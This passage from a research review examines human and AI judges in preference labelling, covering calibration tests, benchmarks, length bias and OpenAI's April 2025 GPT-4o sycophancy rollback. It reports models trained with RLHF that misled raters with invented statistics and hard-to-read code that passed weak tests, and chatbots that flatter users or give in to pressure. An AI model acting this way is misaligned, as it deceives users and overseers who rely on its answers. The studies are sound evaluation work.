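To test significance, score each pair +1 if only Carla matches the others, −1 if only the judge does, and 0 otherwise. The scores average −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With ε at 0.1,

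t = (−0.04 − 0.1) / (0.45 / √100) = −3.1

If the judge were worse than Carla by the full allowance, a value this low would arise about once in a thousand trials, so the judge counts as beating her. The procedure then repeats the test with Ana left out and then Ben, and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

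A judge can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. If we swap the 12 and the 8, t is −1.3 with the crowdworker allowance, so the judge does not beat Carla. With the expert allowance, t is −3.6 and the judge beats her. With the same results, the judge would qualify to replace an expert but not a crowdworker, because the allowance is larger for experts, who cost more.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. Given plain instructions, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset, and at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the number of datasets with a passing model to nine. Within the dataset of skin lesion photographs, every model tested could replace a rater for judging colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

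MT-Bench, where experts compared two chatbots' conversations, was the only one of the ten datasets on which no model passed. It was also the only one that involved choosing between two models' answers, as preference labelling does. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time. But the dataset has only 120 pairs, with about two verdicts on each, so the failure may reflect too little evidence rather than a poor judge.

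A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (2026), does not require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels, replaces one with the AI judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than an allowed margin. Models passed in about half of the cases with real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

A judge scores higher on both tests when it agrees with the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority verdict. In the earlier example, where 84 readers in 100 want a short letter of condolence and 16 want a long one, this judge would choose the short letter every time. It would get a perfect score even though its labels would not show that anyone preferred the long letter. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant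 of the test for tasks where minority opinions matter.

### How much disagreement is taste

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at how often raters split in this way, using the individual verdicts behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. The published version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, but the researchers had access to those too.

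A pair of answers counts as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. Other common causes were formatting, vague requests and literary taste, as with two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Errors in the answers were a likely cause in 14% of the MultiPref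 pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

That is plausible, but reading the pairs isn't enough to confirm it. Raters may agree on many pairs that also differ in length, and a careless click on the necklace question would look like a preference for brevity. Showing the same raters the same pairs again would help distinguish careless clicks from a preference for brevity.

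Whatever its cause, the split disappears when ordinary reward models are trained. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these models scored two answers more closely when people disagreed about which was better. Given one pair that divided people and one on which they agreed, the pair with the closer scores was the divisive one only 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This held even for models trained on every rater's verdict separately. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models identified the divisive pair 58% to 65% of the time and predicted preferences about as accurately as the ordinary ones.

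On MultiPref, an AI judge that could call a tie picked a winner about as often when people's preferences diverged (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). It also consistently favoured one side in some kinds of disagreement. When people were divided over whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Giving such pairs to an AI judge therefore produces labels that mostly favour complying, even though people were divided.

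### Keeping the split among raters

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping the disagreement by replacing the single reward model with a small, weighted set of them. Let p* be the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, and p̂ the total weight of the reward models that score A higher. The set is pairwise calibrated to within ε, here a limit on error, if

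average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

over prompts and pairs of answers. For the condolence letters, one reward model with weight 0.84 that favours the short letter and another with weight 0.16 that favours the long one give an error of zero. A single reward model can only put all the weight on one letter. If it picks the short one, the error is (1 − 0.84)², or about 0.03, and on a pair that divides people evenly the error would be 0.25.

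A policy trained against a single reward model would write short letters for everyone. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy against each reward model, so that one policy learns to write long letters.

The developer must then decide which policy answers a given user. Picking one at random according to the weights preserves variety but suits individuals badly. Readers would get the kind of letter they prefer only 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), compared with 84% if everyone got the short one. The minority would gain, but the majority would lose more. Showing both letters, or letting the user choose a policy, avoids this loss.

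The method does not require records of which rater gave which label, so it can be used on most existing data, but the resulting set of reward models cannot recover real groups of people. If raters split evenly on how long letters should be and again on how long recipes should be, the data do not show whether the same people wanted brevity both times. Many different sets of reward models would fit equally well, and some would combine tastes that no one person has.

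Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. But an approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They build the set one reward model at a time, training each to reduce the error that remains. In their experiments, these sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward model.

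### Rechecking an AI judge every week

An AI judge that passes a test may do worse when the material it judges changes. Netflix had this problem in a trial of short messages that tell viewers why it recommends a title, for instance because it resembles a holiday romance they have watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company kept its judges reliable. Netflix also published an account on its technology blog on 14 October 2026, and FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) summarises that account in Japanese.

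A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, too many for people to read. AI judges checked each one against three pass-or-fail criteria. If a message failed, the writing model received the reason and tried again, up to three times. Netflix dropped any message that still failed.

Netflix tuned the judges on roughly 900 messages that people had labelled, with written reasons for every failure. It changed only the wording of each judge's criterion. It wanted the judges to match people's reasons as well as their verdicts, because a judge that rejects a bad message for the wrong reason leads the writing model to fix the wrong thing.

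Each week during the trial, people regraded about 300 messages. The sample included messages that had passed at once, passed after revision or been dropped, and it favoured newer titles, where problems were most likely to appear first. At least three raters graded each message, and their majority verdict served as the truth. On each measure, such as the share of bad messages caught, Netflix required

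judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters catch 90%, 86% and 82% of the bad messages, their average is 86% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must catch at least 78%. In a harder week the raters might catch 88%, 76% and 64%, which gives an average of 76% and a standard deviation of 12 points, so the judge needs to catch only 52%. Kong and colleagues intend the requirement to drop in this way, so that the judge is not penalised for cases that people also find hard. But the check is therefore weakest when the raters are least consistent, and a standard deviation from three people is only a rough estimate.

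A score below the limit triggers another round of tuning. A person must approve the new wording before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old version in case it needs to switch back. The judges' scores never fell below the limit during the five-week trial, even on new titles, so the retuning process has not yet been used in live service.

The raters still found faults that the scores did not show. Some messages met every criterion but were confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. When a fault kept recurring, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines behind both the raters' grading and the judges' criteria. Agreement between raters and judges could not have exposed these faults, because a message can satisfy the guidelines without being useful to any viewer.

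## Human and AI judges tested against known answers

Agreement rates do not reveal mistakes that judges share. To count these mistakes, researchers give judges a task with a correct answer but withhold the answer. Much as they would when rating open-ended answers, the judges read a request and a model's reply and decide whether the reply is good. Researchers then compare these verdicts with the correct answers to calculate an error rate.

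When judgments are used to train a model, the most harmful mistake is accepting a wrong answer that looks right, because the model can then gain approval without answering correctly more often.

### People judging a model before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading comprehension and programming. Each reading question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Groups of three to five people had agreed on the right answer with no time limit. The model chose an option and argued for it. Then 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, received the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right. Reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would take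 about 15 minutes.

For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests, but they did not see the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. In both tasks, the researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The models had 7 billion parameters. One reading model was trained against a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments. Another was trained against a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitates the raters, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot.

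| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in people's approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the true accuracy of the answers. With the general reward, accuracy on the reading questions went from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would score. People nevertheless approved of more answers after training, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. With the task-specific reward, people's verdicts after training were less accurate than random guessing.

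The raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. In each of the three comparisons, 71% to 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. However, the programming result came from only ten programmers and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

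Both reading models made up evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. In one answer about open-access journals, it invented statistics that a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer layout let the student find the error.

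As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the increase in wrong answers that people accepted was much smaller than with the flawed reward. The models had learned to persuade because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the reward was more flawed than the original paper had described. During training, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 89% did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but had no way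 to check whether it was correct. When they retrained the policy with the original code, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF against the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown how many of the 28% of answers that were still wrong would have convinced people.

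*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that developers with limited computing power commonly shorten inputs, and that it withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check long texts either. This fairly describes some human supervision. But the team's paper had presented its training as standard practice, and a developer who noticed that the policy could not see the story would normally fix the problem.

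The programming result is less affected. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The acceptance rates are still a sound measure of how often people with a few minutes approve wrong answers of this kind, though people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The evidence that ordinary RLHF makes the problem worse is weaker, and comes from ten students judging the output of one small model.

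### AI judges on pairs with one correct answer

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) tests whether AI judges can pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one is correct. The pairs answer difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, did only slightly better than guessing.

Newer models do far better. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including on 350 JudgeBench pairs. It also measured how often the judges agreed with experts' preferences between chatbot answers in MT-Bench. The table shows seven of the judges, with ties left out.

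| Judge | Agreement with experts' preferences (MT-Bench) | Correct answer chosen (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

All seven judges agree with the experts at nearly the same rate, yet GPT-4o picks the wrong answer about nine times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who compared judges only by their agreement with people would have no reason to choose one over another. Llama 3.3 70B would even look like a good choice, because *Reliability without Validity* ranks it fifth of 21 on MT-Bench by Cohen's kappa, although it ranks twentieth on JudgeBench.

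*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows a judge one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25%. It uses new prompts collected from people, because models may have been trained on the prompts in older benchmarks. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork's second series with Qwen3-32B, a general language model four times as large. The reward model scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and 76.4% on JudgeBench, while Qwen3-32B scored 73.2% and 61.5%. The reward model's RewardBench 2 score is somewhat inflated, because Nandakishore picked the model for its place on that benchmark's leaderboard. But it also won clearly on JudgeBench, so a small model trained only to score answers can evidently beat a much larger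 one that has merely been told to judge.

Some of an AI judge's errors come from not knowing the standard it is meant to apply. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model draft several short judging guides for each part of RewardBench 2, using 100 example cases with known verdicts, and kept the guide that worked best on those examples. On the remaining cases, the guides raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score from 68.3% to 86.8%. The score rose by 14 points in mathematics and by 28 in safety, from 68.0% to 96.4%. Although a guide cannot make a judge much better at algebra, it can explain which requests the benchmark expects a model to refuse. The "correct" answer in safety depends partly on a policy that somebody chose, so a judge that follows a different policy will score lower.

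A judge with a high average score can also do badly on one group of cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified answers for accuracy. GPT-5.5 was right 97.1% of the time overall but only 63.1% of the time on one subset of about 140 cases, which accounted for almost all of its errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 93.9% of the time overall and 34.0% of the time on that subset.

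### Confident, long and familiar answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers that varied in assertiveness and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Tone also affected which errors people reported, so asking raters to mark factual mistakes separately does not solve the problem. The usual remedy is to have experts check the facts, with sources and enough time. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The study also found preliminary signs that RLHF makes models more assertive, as one would expect if the reward model learns the raters' preference for assertiveness.

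AI judges have a better-known bias toward long answers. In 2024, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues measured this bias in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a study of a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose.

Their correction estimates how much of each verdict is due to length. In simplified form,

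P(A beats B) = sigmoid(q + cL)

where q is how much better the judge finds A for reasons other than length, L is the difference in length, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and c is the judge's fondness for length. The researchers fit q and c to the judge's verdicts, then set L to zero and recalculate. If q is 0.2 and cL is 0.6, the ordinary win rate is sigmoid(0.8), or 69%, and the length-controlled one is sigmoid(0.2), or 55%. On the benchmark, the correction narrowed the range between concise and verbose answers to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the ranking from public votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

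Length bias may since have shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But tests with known answers can reveal a bias that such a correlation misses. Qwen3-8B, one of those judges, had a correlation of 0.001. Yet in Nandakishore's tests, when the correct answer was the shorter one, it wrongly chose the longer one 34% of the time, compared with 8% for Skywork's reward model. The published rates imply that Qwen3-8B was wrong on only about 14 to 20% of pairs where the correct answer was longer. Some of this gap between its two error rates may arise because pairs with a short correct answer are harder, since benchmark designers sometimes set a plain correct answer against an elaborate wrong one.

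AI judges may also favour their own writing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared AI judges' verdicts with human ones in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Anthropic's Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a bias. GPT-4 also wrote some of the best answers in the set, so preferring them was often correct.

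Known answers help show whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are better or because it is biased toward them. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's correct one more often than it chooses another model's wrong answer over its own correct one, quality cannot be the reason. Developers commonly guard against this bias by using a judge from another company or by pooling the verdicts of judges from several companies. Excluding only the model under test from judging may not be enough, since models from the same company often learn from similar data and may share a style.

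### Critiques that help people find flaws

A rater with three minutes to judge a long text could use help deciding where to look. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques pointing out what a summary had got wrong or left out. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately written to mislead. This case matters most if training makes models more persuasive. Wen and colleagues note that most later studies of AI assistance did not test it on errors that are meant to be hard to see.

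A critic that finds more flaws does not always improve the verdict, because it can be wrong too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a later OpenAI model to criticise code. People preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers for 63% of naturally occurring errors, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false bugs.

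Skywork's reward models provide newer evidence, from 2025, though the annotators had more help than critiques alone. Their labels improved the reward model far more when they could consult AI-written notes, a search engine and AI models. The experiment measured how useful the labels were for training, not how often the annotators were wrong. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the AI models and how much from the search engine, which a critic trained only on the text it is given cannot replace.

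### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

A judge's accuracy on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how well it will match people's preferences. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 AI judges on both. Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, chose the correct answer in 93.5% of JudgeBench pairs and 94.4% of pairs drawn from RewardBench 2. On Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences from the Arena website, it agreed with people only 59.0% of the time. Not all of the remaining 41% are errors, since the voters might well have disagreed with one another. But an AI judge can often identify the correct answer to a mathematics problem by solving it, which it cannot do when judging a condolence letter.

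Cao and colleagues also had the judges compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy, to find out where they disagreed. Two judges who chose different winners still gave the same verdict on 85.9% of these qualities. In one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 judges in the comparison found plan B more specific, and the 18 whose verdicts did not depend on the order of the answers found plan A more insightful. Yet 11 of the 19 preferred one plan overall and eight preferred the other. The judges saw much the same differences but gave them different weight. Seven people who judged 21 contested pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing on 92.8% of the separate qualities and 57.6% of the overall verdicts.

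When two judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. Benchmarks like JudgeBench therefore test a quality that judges often perceive differently, and a good score is useful for any open-ended task that involves facts. These benchmarks can't determine how much weight accuracy should get relative to warmth or brevity.

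Those weights have to come from people. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and used labels from each dataset, most of them human preferences, to learn how much each quality should count. All 21 judges improved, and their average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, 128 to 256 were enough for most of the gain. The same method showed that longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so whether a judge is wrong to prefer longer answers can depend on the labels it is tested against.

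Human judges' mistakes probably carry over more directly to open-ended outputs. These outputs often contain factual claims, and raters usually have no source at hand to check them. The reward model that never saw the story is a poor example of how a careful developer would train one, but a rater reading advice about an unfamiliar illness is in a similar position. The rater can judge how convincing the advice sounds but not whether the dose is right. A condolence letter makes few factual claims, so raters are less likely to make this kind of mistake when judging one.

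## ChatGPT: user ratings, the 2025 sycophancy failure and paid reviewers

ChatGPT users can rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings cost OpenAI almost nothing and come from the people the answers are meant to serve. But users, unlike paid raters, often have a personal stake in what the answer says. Someone who asks whether they were right to walk out on a friend may well prefer to hear yes. Training on such ratings may therefore encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people so much.

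### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

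OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

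A simple model shows how changes that are harmless one at a time could do this. Suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user approval

where w is the weight on user approval. A user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. With invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change to the training raises w from 0 to 0.2, the candid answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. The same is true of a second change of the same size, tested separately. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattering answers more common, although nobody decided to reward flattery. OpenAI did not say what its primary signal was or how much weight each signal had, so the real balance is unknown.

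OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company's mistake was to focus too much on short-term feedback and not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records only how a user feels about an answer in the moment. The person with the weak business plan may click it today and lose their savings next year, with no later rating to correct the first.

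### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of test prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. It also checks for safety risks, has experienced staff try the model, and runs an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The A/B test also looked good. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used ChatGPT. These are all signs that users like the answers, and the new reward had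 trained the model to give answers users like, so a bad result was very unlikely.

Only the staff who tried the model had doubts. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

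OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, adjust training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, build more guardrails for honesty, and let users choose among several personalities.

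The promise to block a release on qualitative evidence would have mattered more than the others in April, because the staff's doubts were the only warning. It is also hard to keep, because a company may have to delay a popular update and lose a measurable gain when a few testers dislike the tone, before it knows how much harm the update would do.

### How often flattery beats a correct answer

OpenAI had reason to expect that rewarding approval would encourage flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then looked for the cause in the preference labels.

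They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human label with

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each φ (phi) is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does, and each α (alpha) is how much that feature counts. The formula predicted 71.3% of labels it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature moved the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. The labels therefore favoured agreement only slightly, other things being equal. A policy trained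 hard on them can still pick up a slight preference and exaggerate it.

For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

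The sycophantic replies behind these figures were unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each prompt and used another reward model to pick the best one. The bare corrections gave no details, so part of the 95% probably reflects a preference for fuller answers. The 45% is stronger evidence because the sycophantic reply was compared with a correction that was also a full answer.

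Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each pair of explained correction and sycophantic reply. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief. That user would presumably be harder to persuade, so the experiment may understate how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favor flattery.

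A later Stanford University experiment, published in *Science* in March 2026 by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, involved people with a stake in the answer. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, reports that among 2,405 participants, those who had one conversation with a flattering AI about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault dropped from 75% to 50%. Those who talked to the flattering AI also trusted it more and were keener to use it again, which would count as an improvement in an A/B test.

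### Whether preference labels are the main cause

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) reexamined the labels with a stricter definition of sycophancy, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. An AI judge rated how far each answer endorsed the user's view in three sets of human comparisons. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. The last column gives the same gap for mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships.

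| Source of the verdicts | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed less | Gap | Gap on mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Users voting on Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

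In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. The overall gaps are modest and often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user states a correct fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But the Chatbot Arena votes fit OpenAI's experience better. Like thumbs ratings, they come from users judging replies to their own prompts, and they clearly favoured replies that agreed with mistaken moral claims.

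Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and argue that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only been trained to continue text and imitate example answers, their scores on three sycophancy benchmarks were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Imitation training had its largest effect on personal advice questions, where it raised SmolLM3's score from 41% to 77%.

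This is good evidence that developers should check their example answers for flattery, but weaker evidence about human approval. Tülu 3's preference labels came from GPT-4o, not people, and none of the three models' developers used a reward based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from the users who had asked the questions. Also, if a chatbot trained on human labels wrote some of the example answers, the habits it learned from those labels would show up in the new model at the imitation stage. The GPT-4o update still shows that later training can matter, since OpenAI removed the extra sycophancy by going back to an earlier version of the same model.

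AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for 20 admirable qualities chosen as likely to encourage it. The criteria for "social harmony", for example, rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. For each quality, the researchers trained one small Llama model against a judge using the criteria and another against a judge that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. Among criteria for 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

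### Sycophancy in current models

A Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models found that sycophancy was one of three that had grown, while almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Губайловский describes the study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report.

Models differ a great deal in how often they give in to a user's pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. In its running example, a team lead wants help with a complaint that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, but has no evidence of intent. The model fails if it accepts the accusation because the user insists. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra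 at 27.4%, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (one of the eight models) failed on only one of them, kept that one.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. It also made the models colder. In a separate set of conversations, the share in which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what the user had said about their feelings or circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer instruction asking for both accuracy and warmth avoided this but reduced sycophancy less, with Gemini failing 24.9% of the time. The researchers wrote that instruction to suit their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

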